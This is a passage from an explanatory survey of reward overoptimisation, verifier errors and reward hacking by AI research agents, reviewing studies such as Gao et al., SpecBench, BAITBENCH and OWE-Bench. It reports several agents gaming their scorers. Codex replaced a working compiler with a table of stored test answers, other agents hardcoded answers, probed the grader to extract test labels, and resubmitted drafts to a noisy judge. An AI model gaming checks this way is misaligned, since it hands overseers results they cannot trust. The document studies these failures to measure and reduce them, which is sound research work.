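The value of a sets the early gains from optimisation and b sets how quickly they wear off. Both come from fitting the data and differ between the two methods. Under best-of-n selection the benefit, a × d, grows in proportion to the distance, while the harm, b × d², grows with its square. Gold reward therefore peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back where it started at d = a/b. This table uses the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25:

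| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The best n here is about 150. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). It comes at a greater distance because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement. The two methods look much more alike when plotted against the proxy's score, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard different methods have optimised.

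Random noise like that in the selection calculation could explain why gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy's score, but not why gold reward falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. As optimisation continues, the answers become less like those the proxy learned from, and its scores become less reliable.

Larger reward models were harder to over-optimise. b fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew, roughly in line with its logarithm. In the example above, halving b would move the peak from d = 2 to d = 4 and double the highest gold reward. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

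The size of the model being optimised had a limited effect. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, since it started from a better position. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold was nearly the same.

The experiment is limited because its gold model is itself a reward model and may share errors with the proxies. It also leaves out any difference between what people choose and what they really want. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to use adversarial strategies, and warned that the formulas might break down for stronger models.

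### KL penalties and early stopping

Developers often try to prevent overoptimisation with a *KL penalty*, which charges the model for moving away from its starting point:

adjusted reward = proxy reward − λ × KL divergence

A larger λ keeps the model closer to the kind of answers on which the proxy is reliable. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, however, the penalty raised the proxy score at each distance without measurably improving the gold reward there. It affected gold reward only by making training settle at a shorter distance, much like stopping the run early. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

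*Early stopping* ends training before the target starts to fall. It works well if the developer knows when the target peaks, but the proxy's score cannot show this because it rises both before and after the peak. The developer needs to measure the target separately, such as by having people rate the model at several points in training.

Developers can also collect new human judgements during training and update the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that doing this k times, at equal distances, would raise the final gold reward by b × d × ln k. They assume, without testing it, that a and b stay the same after each update. The updates would reduce the fall caused by unfamiliar answers but not the loss from noise.

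### Do verifiable rewards avoid the problem?

A *verifier*, the program that computes a verifiable reward, can also accept wrong answers. Experiments from 2026 suggest that the pattern of its errors matters more than their number.

Random errors in the reward do little harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B on short programming problems and added noise to the reward. The model's results stayed within about one percentage point of those from noise-free training at noise rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%, although the confidence intervals allow for larger losses.

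If the verifier gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time, a correct program earns the reward 80% of the time and a wrong one 20%. Correct programs still earn more on average, so training still favours them. The difference between the two reward rates, here 0.6, is known as Youden's index. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies how much noise it takes for learning to fail or reverse. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, summarises that paper's result as a sharp transition that depends on this index.

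If three weak tests miss a bug, they miss it every time, so the errors in real tests aren't random. Zhang measured the effect by training models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 250 programming tasks. One group earned rewards for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing about 100 extra tests per task. Everything else was the same.

The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points, and nearly half of the suspect programs that earned rewards in the main experiment were definitely wrong. The rest failed the extra tests, possibly because those tests were flawed. Yet the models trained on the weak tests finished only 0.2 points behind on held-out tasks, with an upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap. The share of wrong programs that earned rewards didn't grow over 400 training steps, and the models were already writing the same wrong programs before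 training. Zhang concludes that training probably didn't teach the models to exploit the tests.

Other experiments found much more damage. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a small model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that was right in those two places and wrong elsewhere. After 20 rounds, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

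Moya and colleagues also worked out when reward can rise while correctness falls. Suppose a verifier accepts 50% of answers and 30% of the accepted answers are wrong, so 35% of all answers are accepted and correct. If acceptance rises to 70% but the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises to 60%, only 28% of all answers are accepted and correct. Accepted errors contribute to the training signal in proportion to their frequency, so they can become more common during training. In a simpler simulation, correctness improved throughout when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. At 30% it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined from the beginning.

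In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in logic puzzles. The model is given descriptions of trains and has to find a rule for which ones go east, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier checks only whether the rule labels each train correctly, so listing the eastbound trains by name also passes. Helff and colleagues detect this by renaming the trains, which breaks a list of names but not a real rule.

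They then trained two copies of the same base model that differed only in the verifier. With the original verifier, a gap opened partway through training between the verifier's score and the score after renaming, and it kept widening. With a verifier that renamed the trains, the gap stayed near zero.

The results probably differ because some errors let a model use one strategy on many tasks. Copying the hint worked on all of Moya and colleagues' prompts, and listing names works on any train puzzle. No such general strategy was apparent in Zhang's weak tests. In the largest category of wrong programs that Zhang examined, all 55 were different. But Zhang's models were small and trained only briefly, so larger models might still find something to exploit. And Moya and colleagues had deliberately taught their model the shortcut before reinforcement learning began.

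### Which errors do the most harm?

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, compared several kinds of error on a task whose true score a computer can calculate exactly. The model has to explain why an access policy allowed or blocked an action, by naming the features that mattered, such as the user's role or the tool involved. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of features, so a program can work out exactly which ones determined each decision. The model's true score was 0.731 before this training, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The table gives the score after 150 training steps, with two values where they ran the experiment twice:

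| What the reward measured | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| The exact true score | 0.838, 0.905 |
| The true score under a policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| The true score, with 5% noise on each feature | 0.821 |
| The true score, with 15% noise on each feature | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Only whether the decision was right | 0.714 |
| Whether the named features were enough to determine the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

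The reward in the last row has no penalty for naming irrelevant features, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In one case it named eight features when three were enough. In the first of the two runs, the proxy score on held-out cases reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667.

The missing rule did little harm because it changed the explanations' scores but barely changed their ranking. Rewarding only the decision failed because the model nearly always got the decision right, so almost every answer earned full reward and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. The 15% noise affected about 80% of explanations because it applied to each of ten features separately.

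Arunkumar and colleagues found that verifiers which overrate answers did more damage than those which underrate them, with the same amount of ranking error. Training can move towards an overrated behaviour, whereas underrating a behaviour only wastes some of the training signal. The size of the damage was much less consistent than this pattern. Padding reduced performance by an average of 0.218 compared with the exact reward in the original experiments, but by only 0.017 to 0.096 when they repeated the work with different software and models.

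### Can developers detect the errors from the reward?

Moya and colleagues prove that, in general, the records of a training run cannot show whether the verifier is accepting wrong answers. The same verifier could accept only correct answers in one possible world and some wrong answers in another. The model would write the same answers and earn the same rewards in both, so the records would be identical, and no monitoring program that uses only those records could tell the two worlds apart.

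For the same reason, no penalty based only on the model and the verifier can guarantee fewer wrong answers without also losing correct ones. This includes KL penalties, although they may still help in a particular case.

The proof no longer applies once someone independently checks some of the answers. When Moya and colleagues supplied true verdicts for a quarter of the accepted answers and adjusted the training to use them, 95.2% of the model's answers were correct, instead of 2.2%.

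### Can any proxy be completely safe?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues formally defined a safe proxy in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (NeurIPS 2022). They call a proxy *unhackable* if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward.

In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot can't partly clean a room. Any gain on this proxy is at least one room, and the most the owner can lose in exchange is the kitchen.

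The guarantee no longer holds if the robot can act at random. Policy A always cleans the attic and nothing else, so its proxy and true rewards are both 1. Policy B always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time, so its proxy reward is 0.9 and its true reward is 1.9. Switching from B to A raises the proxy reward slightly but nearly halves the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the normal situation. If a policy can assign any probabilities to its actions, as a language model can, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Probabilities can change by tiny amounts, so a policy can always trade a tiny loss on the proxy for a larger gain in something the proxy undervalues, or the reverse.

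The blog post *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, which summarises the work, notes that the theorem also holds for policies sufficiently close to a given base policy, so it still applies when a model is kept close to its starting point.

The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never move from one to the other or the loss of true reward would be negligible. Almost every useful proxy is therefore hackable. The theorem doesn't show which ones will cause trouble, so developers need evidence about the errors a particular model can find.

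### The proxy-quality gap in automated research

Akhbari applies the same distinction to research agents. In this notation, e is the score that the system maximises and q is the true quality of the result, which nobody can compute directly. The *proxy-quality gap* of a run is the difference between them:

gap = |e(run) − q(result)|

The formula treats overstatement and understatement alike, although a search for high scores mostly finds overstatement. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure that distinguishes the two. It is an agent's score with a shortcut minus its score on the same task without one, which researchers can sometimes calculate.

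Akhbari points out that the risk depends on the total number of runs a system has scored. An evolutionary search with ten generations of 100 candidates has scored 1,000 runs, so in the earlier bug example it would have the same 63% chance of finding the bug as a single batch of 1,000.

Capping the number of scored runs is therefore a form of early stopping for research agents. In that example, stopping at 100 candidates gives a better result than continuing to 1,000. But the best score keeps rising, so the agent gets no sign that it should stop. Karpathy's autoresearch loop, for example, runs until a person ends it.

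Whether more measurement closes the gap between a score and real ability depends on what causes the gap. METR found through 40 re-runs that some agents' speedrun gains were luck. But if a Parameter Golf contestant had a bug in the byte count, every re-run would repeat the error, so finding it would take a different kind of check.

Akhbari also divides the complaint that research agents lack "taste" into two problems. An agent may propose too few good ideas, or its evaluator may score ideas badly. Better proposals can make up for some of the weakness in the score. In the selection calculation, suppose one agent's candidates are better by one unit on average. The highest-scoring of 10 candidates from this agent has an expected quality of 2.09, compared with 1.77 for the highest-scoring of 100 from the weaker agent. Its score also overstates its quality by less, 1.09 instead of 1.77, and with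 only 10 candidates the agent is much less likely to run into a rare bug.

This advantage could disappear if better agents are also better at finding bugs. Gao and colleagues saw no sign of this when they compared two sizes of model in 2022, but Helff and colleagues did in newer models. As they raised GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort from low to medium to high, the number of shortcuts rose from 0 to 32 to 84.

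## How often do research agents raise the score without doing the task?

Published figures range from a fraction of 1% of runs to more than 80%. Much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers count, because an agent can get a high score with a poor result in several ways. It may exploit the scorer, knowing that the user wants something else. It may misunderstand the task, as GPT-5.1 Codex Max apparently did when it trained on PostTrainBench's mislabelled test questions. Or it may overfit, doing honest work that happens to suit the visible tests.

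Li and colleagues, who built HackBench, count a run as reward hacking only if the agent subverts the measurement instead of accomplishing the task. A reviewer has to read the record of the run to tell, because the score can look the same either way. Most controlled studies use an easier method and compare a score the agent could see with one it couldn't. This shows how far the visible score overstates the result, but it doesn't show why.

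### Gains that disappear in use

Weco AI, a company that makes research agents, measured this overstatement in thousands of runs. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, include the study as an earlier version of their work. Agents had 100 steps to improve a program. At each step the agent edited the code and ran a public test, and a search procedure chose which version to develop next. The researchers used a private test, closer to real use, to check the results:

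- On KernelBench, a set of 43 tasks about GPU kernels, the public test timed the kernel alone. The private test measured how fast a whole model trained with that kernel in it.
- On ten problems from ALE-Bench, which covers tasks such as scheduling and packing, the public test used some of the cases and the private test used the full set.

Zhao and colleagues labelled a result as reward hacking if it improved the public score but not the private one. By that definition, the rate was 73.8% on KernelBench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench. These averages cover three models and five versions of the agent, four of which sometimes stopped to review their own work. Without such reviews, the rates were:

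| Model | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate on one benchmark and the lowest on the other, so the table doesn't show that any of these models is generally more honest than the others.

Some results that fit the definition of reward hacking are clear faults. A kernel might switch off calculations that a model needs for training, or run fast only on the array sizes in the test. But a real improvement can also fail the private test. Suppose a kernel takes up 2% of training time and an agent makes it 1.5 times as fast. Training then speeds up by 0.7%. If measurements of training speed have a standard deviation of 1%, about a quarter of them would show no gain, and in those cases the study would count a working kernel as reward hacking.

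On KernelBench, the gap between the share of tasks with a public gain and the share with a private gain grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps of a run to 57.8 points after 100. Zhao and colleagues think that agents find most of the real improvements early and that later steps increasingly select exploits.

These two numbers don't show whether each gain becomes less trustworthy as runs get longer. If 60% of public gains were false throughout the run, the gap would be 26.4 points once agents had improved 44% of the tasks, and 57.8 points once they had improved 96%. Longer runs would then produce more false gains only because they produced more gains overall.

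### Programs that pass their tests

SpecBench applies the same idea to larger programs. In its 30 tasks, agents build software from a written specification, from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features that the specification requires to work together. In a database task, for example, the agent can see separate tests for joining tables and for grouping rows, while a hidden test does both in a single query. A reference program passes both sets of tests, so an agent could in principle do the same.

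Nearly every agent scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. For Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, the gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search methods that Zhao and colleagues tried, including an autoresearch loop like Karpathy's.

The largest gaps occurred in the longest programs. For each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, the 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points. Length explains only about a fifth of the variation, though, and some short programs also had features that were hard to combine.

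In the most blatant case, the task was to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The program it submitted looked up each test in the table and printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search dropped that version because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

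Such deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, the agent had written separate code for each feature and the pieces didn't work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. The program was unfinished, and the agent may not have detected the fault.

Zhao and colleagues call the difference in pass rates the "reward hacking gap". The name suggests intent, which the gap doesn't measure. They also used a well-known set of test programs, instead of SpecBench, to test a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. Its gap was 14.5 points, nearly all of it because the compiler accepted invalid programs, such as one that declares the same variable twice. Nobody had tried to cheat, but the tests used in development contained only valid programs.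 A small gap also doesn't show that a program works, since one that fails every test would have a gap of zero.

### How much of the gap is deliberate?

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measured overfitting and deliberate cheating separately. The researchers gave 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Each model attempted each task eight times. On 21 of the tasks, the researchers could score the same submission both on cases that the agent could test and on hidden ones. Scores averaged 18 points lower on the hidden cases.

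The team also audited every run for intentional cheating and gave a zero wherever an exploit had reached the submitted work. This changed only eight of 2,912 scores, because the other runs with exploits had already scored zero. Even if all eight had earned full marks, they would have raised the average by only about 0.3 points. Unless the audit missed a lot of cheating, almost all of the 18-point gap has another cause.

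The agents also overestimated their hidden scores by 21 points on average. That fits ordinary overfitting, in which the agent underestimates how much its result depends on the visible cases.

Few exploits succeeded, partly because of how Cole and colleagues built the benchmark. Before accepting a task, they told agents to maximise the score without doing the work, gave them the verifier's source code in some trials, and had reviewers check the task for weaknesses. Many research scorers have not been tested or reviewed in this way.

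Counting only successful exploits also understates how often agents try to cheat. When METR looked for cheating by o3 in 2025, it first checked unusually high scores on RE-Bench. It then read every run in the three task groups where those scores had involved cheating, and found far more examples, because many attempts had failed.

### What agents do when a shortcut is available

In BAITBENCH, Prasad and colleagues put a shortcut in the data that agents were free to ignore. The agents worked in a loop like autoresearch, with training data, a public test set and a program that scored their predictions. A held-out set, which the agents never saw, lacked the shortcut.

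One of the three tasks shows how this works. Each row of data belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the agent has to predict a number:

target = effect of the features + offset for that entity + noise

The features account for 40% of the variation, the entity's offset for 40% and noise for 20%. Each entity has four rows in the training data and one in the public test, so an agent can estimate its offset by looking up earlier rows. The held-out set contains only new entities, whose offsets nobody can look up. If the total variance is 1, the typical errors (root mean square, lower is better) should be roughly as follows:

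| Method | Public test | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the effect of the features | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Average the entity's earlier targets, or all targets if it is new | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Combine the two | 0.50 | 0.77 |

In the second task, every row of the public test has near-copies in the training data with exactly the same target, so copying those targets gives a perfect score. The labels in the third task are random, like coin flips, so an honest agent can only report that there is nothing to learn.

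Two language models checked each submission for reward hacking and flagged 57.1% of them across seven agents and 1,258 runs. The rate was 82.5% on the entity task, 72.5% on the near-copies and 16.3% on the coin flips. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, 20.8%. Kimi's rate is low partly because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. In its other runs, the rate was 46.8%.

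But using an entity's history isn't always cheating. A company predicting the behaviour of existing customers should use what it knows about each one. In half of the runs, the instructions were to get the best score, with no mention of overlap between the data sets. The judges' definition also included ordinary optimisation that settled on a flawed proxy, so a run being flagged doesn't imply that the agent intended to cheat.

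The agents' own notes give better evidence of what they knew. A further model read the notes from the 681 runs that both judges had flagged:

| What the agent wrote | Share of flagged runs |
|---|---|
| Identified the shortcut and presented it as a success | 42.7% |
| Questioned whether the method was valid, but submitted it | 16.6% |
| Mentioned only a general risk of overfitting | 33.0% |
| Showed no awareness, or left no usable notes | 7.6% |

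The clearest cases of knowing exploitation are the 16.6%, or 113 runs, which make up 9% of all runs in the study. That figure is probably an underestimate. In the other half of the runs, agents had instructions to treat any gain from duplication or entity overlap as invalid, which makes misunderstanding a weaker explanation, and the judges still found reward hacking in 54.0% of those runs.

The shortcut can also be an accident, as in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026). Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues compared two agents on a problem from their own app, which checks people's memorisation of the Quran. The app must identify which verses someone recited, and where each one begins and ends, from an error-filled automatic transcript. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, made three attempts each, with the same instructions, the same empty starting file and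 a limit of 30 experiments or one hour. The score was the sum of three error rates, so lower was better.

The first study had no held-out data, and the scorer printed the right answer whenever a program made a mistake. All six runs reached the same general method. Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, declined to write special cases for individual recordings, and averaged 0.078. Codex did better, averaging 0.007, but its final programs had between 19 and 41 verse numbers written into the code, while Claude Code's had none. One Codex program matched a single garbled transcript to its answer. Two Codex programs scored better than the correct answers would have, because the answer key was inconsistent in two places.

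Codex broke no rule, since the instructions did not forbid memorising answers. It wrote the special cases on purpose, but it may have taken the instruction to lower the score literally.

For a second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues set aside 107 of the 258 recordings, told both agents about the held-out set, stopped printing the answers and isolated the runs from one another. In an earlier attempt, a Codex run had read another agent's unfinished solution through the shared version history. Codex no longer wrote any verse numbers into its code. On the held-out recordings, its average error in finding and separating verses was 0.085, compared with 0.121 for Claude Code. Codex did worse on the full score only because one of its programs classified ordinary speech as recitation. The held-out set had only two recordings of ordinary speech, so Codex lost half a point for that mistake.

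The agent that memorised answers in the first study wrote the better general method in the second, when it could no longer memorise them. The best program had a held-out error of 0.079 and has since replaced the app's hand-built system, which had an error of 0.760. The comparison covers only three runs per agent on one task, so it can't show that either agent has a lasting habit. Four things also changed between the two studies, so it's unclear which of them stopped the memorising.

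### What researchers miss in long runs

The alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, has described three of its own automated research projects. They show how hard it is to tell from the score whether a run went well, though they aren't controlled experiments and don't measure how often agents raise the score without doing the task. In each project, a group of four to six Claude agents typically worked for about 16 hours and submitted a couple of hundred results to a shared leaderboard. To check on an agent, the researchers copied its conversation partway through and asked the copy what it was trying to achieve. A model then rated how well the answer and the agent's behaviour matched the researchers' intention.

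The first project was to teach a model sets of invented associations, such as red with dog and triangle, without making it less coherent. The score climbed steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The check-ins showed that one agent had dropped its own work to copy a competitor, and another had stopped using the public test and was tuning directly against the held-out score. A third had decided the held-out score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical versions, hoping one would score well by chance. None of this noticeably harmed the overall result, which is partly why the researcher missed it.

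In the second project, agents had to give a model a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) that would survive further training. Their first attempts reached the maximum score, so the metric was no longer a useful guide. The agents then devised harder tests and used them to find a method that worked. The team considers this its most successful run by far, and a repeat went much the same way. It suspects that the agents focused on the task's purpose because they could no longer raise the score. One task, even repeated, can't establish that, but these agents did keep working without a rising score.

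In the third project, agents had to write a blog post giving evidence that the AI safety community had absorbed its opinions from Claude. A language model scored the drafts. The agents noticed that its scores varied at random, so they resubmitted the same text until it received a high one. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The researchers stepped in, but the agents kept following their original instruction to maximise the score.

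When the team repeated this project with a different model, the researcher dismissed the whole run as worthless, but the check-ins revealed real work that the researcher had overlooked. One agent, restarted with an empty memory, had collected data from a research forum. The researcher had made the opposite mistake with the first project, judging it too generously. The team adds that asking agents to argue for a fixed conclusion may have encouraged the bad behaviour.

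### A self-improving agent that cheated less

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that agents cheated less after repeated selection for high scores, although such selection might have been expected to increase cheating. The paper's system, AIDE², rewrites the code that controls how an agent searches, what it remembers and how it prompts the underlying model, but doesn't change the model itself. Over eight days, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites of a simple research agent and accepted seven. It tested each version on the same research tasks with the same budget, and kept a rewrite only if the programs the agent produced did better on hidden data.

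The researchers then measured reward hacking on GPU kernels, a type of task that had played no part in the selection. They tested 38 combinations of a kernel and a model that would use it:

| Agent | Reward hacking | Combinations out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% | 21 |
| Version accepted at step 47 | 39% | 15 |
| Version accepted at step 85 | 32% | 12 |
| Weco's human-designed agent | 39% | 15 |

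The fall from 21 to 12 is about twice the standard error if the combinations are independent, and less certain if they aren't. The final version and the human-designed agent differ by three combinations, which could easily be chance.

Selection never measured cheating, but it did work against overfitting. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that were graded had beaten the current agent on the visible scores but not on hidden data. In the final version, every prompt that asks for code also reminds the model that a private test will decide the score and that it should prefer robust solutions. This may explain some of the improvement, although Srikanth and colleagues did not test which rewrites were responsible. The percentages are also shares of all 38 combinations, so an agent that sped up fewer kernels would have a lower rate even if it were just as prone to cheating.

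These rates aren't comparable with the 73.8% in Weco's earlier study. The later study counted a kernel as reward hacking if it was more than 2% faster on its own and then either crashed or lost over half of that gain in training. A kernel that was 50% faster alone and 10% faster in training would count under this definition but not under the earlier one. The later study also used a different model and shorter runs, of 20 steps instead of 100.

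### Why do the rates differ?

Telling an agent not to cheat has a surprisingly small and erratic effect. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints METR's 2025 results for several versions of a prompt:

| Addition to the prompt | Reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A request to keep to the approach the designer had in mind | 95% |
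| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| The same request, with "reward hack" in place of "cheat" | 70% |
| A request to avoid shortcuts because the work will support Alzheimer's research | 70% |

All these figures are multiples of five, which is consistent with 20 runs per version. If so, a difference of 10 points is only two runs.

BAITBENCH had a larger sample, and its rule against invalid gains cut the rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. Asking agents to look for exploits in their own work was no more reliable. In Weco's first study, such a review after each apparent improvement lowered the rate on KernelBench from 78.5% to 59.1% but raised it on ALE-Bench from 44.1% to 64.8%.

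Specific prohibitions may work better than general appeals. When Prasad and colleagues removed four rules from PostTrainBench's instructions, including the ban on training with test questions, Claude cheated in four of five runs, compared with none of four when the rules were in place. They also ran the original autoresearch loop with five agents and saw no clear cheating, even after telling the agents that funding depended on the results. They attribute this to the loop's detailed instructions and strict record-keeping. But BAITBENCH used much of the same procedure, and most of its agents cheated, so the lack of an easy shortcut in autoresearch may matter more.

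How often agents do this also depends on how much of the scoring they can see. Codex's special cases in the Quran study depended on a scorer that printed the answers, and METR's rate for o3 was far higher where the model could read the scoring function. Showing an agent more of the tests can help, though. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap on the database task shrank from 35 points to 9 because the agent could find out what was broken, but the gap on the C compiler task grew by 25 points.

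Longer runs give an agent more chances to find an exploit, and most of Codex's lead in the first Quran study came after Claude Code had stopped. In SpecBench, extra steps did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it. But longer runs also produce more real progress. Cole and colleagues gave six models increasing amounts of time, and all six did better on the hidden cases when they had more time.

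It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps. Rogero notes that a report from the software company Cursor found the opposite for most models, as did ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. These findings may be compatible, because the benchmarks measure different things. SpecBench's gap comes mainly from programs whose parts don't work together, and a better programmer makes fewer such mistakes. ImpossibleBench measures only a model's tendency and ability to exploit the tests.

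How hard a task is for a model may matter more than the model's ability alone. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that didn't cheat on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions. An agent has less to gain from a shortcut when it can raise the score by doing the work, but research often involves problems that the agent can't yet solve.

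## Do real gains carry over to other tasks, models and scales?

An agent can follow every rule and find a reproducible improvement that is useless elsewhere. For example, halving the batch size helped in the O'Reilly engineer's five-minute runs but may do nothing for a five-week run. Developers usually want a method they can apply to new data, or to a model that is too expensive to experiment on. They therefore need to know whether gains *transfer*, meaning that a gain found on one task, model or scale also appears on others.

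In two Anthropic studies from 2026, researchers directly tested whether gains carry over by trying their agents' best methods on tasks and models that were not used in the search for those methods.

### Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this problem called *weak-to-strong supervision*, in which a strong model learns from labels from a weaker model. The weaker model stands in for the human supervisor.

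Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to a team of Claude agents. The teacher was a chat model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student was a base model with 4 billion. In the main task, a model had to judge which of two chat replies was better. The teacher's labels were often wrong, so the student had to learn from them without copying the mistakes. The score was the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

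PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has recovered 10 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so its PGR is 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. With the invented accuracies above, these scores would mean an accuracy of 64.6% for the researchers and 79.4% for the agents. The agents worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

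The comparison somewhat favours the agents. The people tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked and got a PGR back each time, so they were selecting methods on the test data. This probably makes the 0.97 a little too high, although selection alone is unlikely to explain such a large lead.

Some of the agents' methods had little to do with learning from a weak teacher. On a second task, judging answers to mathematics problems, the agents found that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. On a third task, judging computer programs, they ran the programs, and also grouped them by which model had written them and worked out which groups were more reliable. Agents sometimes trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. They also found they could extract test labels by changing one prediction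 at a time and checking whether the PGR rose. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of this. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

Researchers often test on unfamiliar data to catch shortcuts, and each task included such a test. The mathematics test used problems from a different source and the programming test used harder ones, but the shortcuts still worked. If the most common answer is often correct in both sets of problems, testing on the second set cannot reveal that an agent relies on it. Wen and colleagues therefore ran the main search on chat replies, where they had found the data harder to exploit, and used the other two tasks to check transfer.

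The researchers took two methods that the agents had found while working on chat replies and applied them to mathematics and programming, changing only the settings. The highest-scoring method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming, because it relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much worse for code.

Finally, the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method uses the strong model's preference between two replies to estimate whether the teacher's label is wrong, and corrects the label if so. It had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models, but on Sonnet 4 it improved the held-out score by half a point, which was within the noise. The base model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels.

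Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited these preferences badly, since they made the model choose between A and B without reasoning first. They also didn't use their best method here, the one that scored 0.97, and it might have done better. But the failure resembles the one on programming, where a method also depended on good guesses from the strong model and those guesses were poor. Wen and colleagues conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models the agents worked with, and work elsewhere only if those features are present.

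### Reducing ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, made it harder to succeed with a narrow trick. They had agents reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small open models, one at a time, and scored each attempt on several benchmarks. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method could train a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents could not see test questions or train on a stronger model's answers.

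For each benchmark, the researchers calculated a *closed fraction*:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) ÷ (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before the agents' training, and the optimum is a perfect score of 1. If a model improves from 0.4 to 0.7, it has closed 0.3 of a 0.6 gap, so the closed fraction is 0.5. A negative value means the model got worse.

The agents then had to maximise the *geometric mean* of three to five closed fractions. For two benchmarks, this is the square root of their product. It rewards even progress, as these examples show:

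| First benchmark | Second benchmark | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
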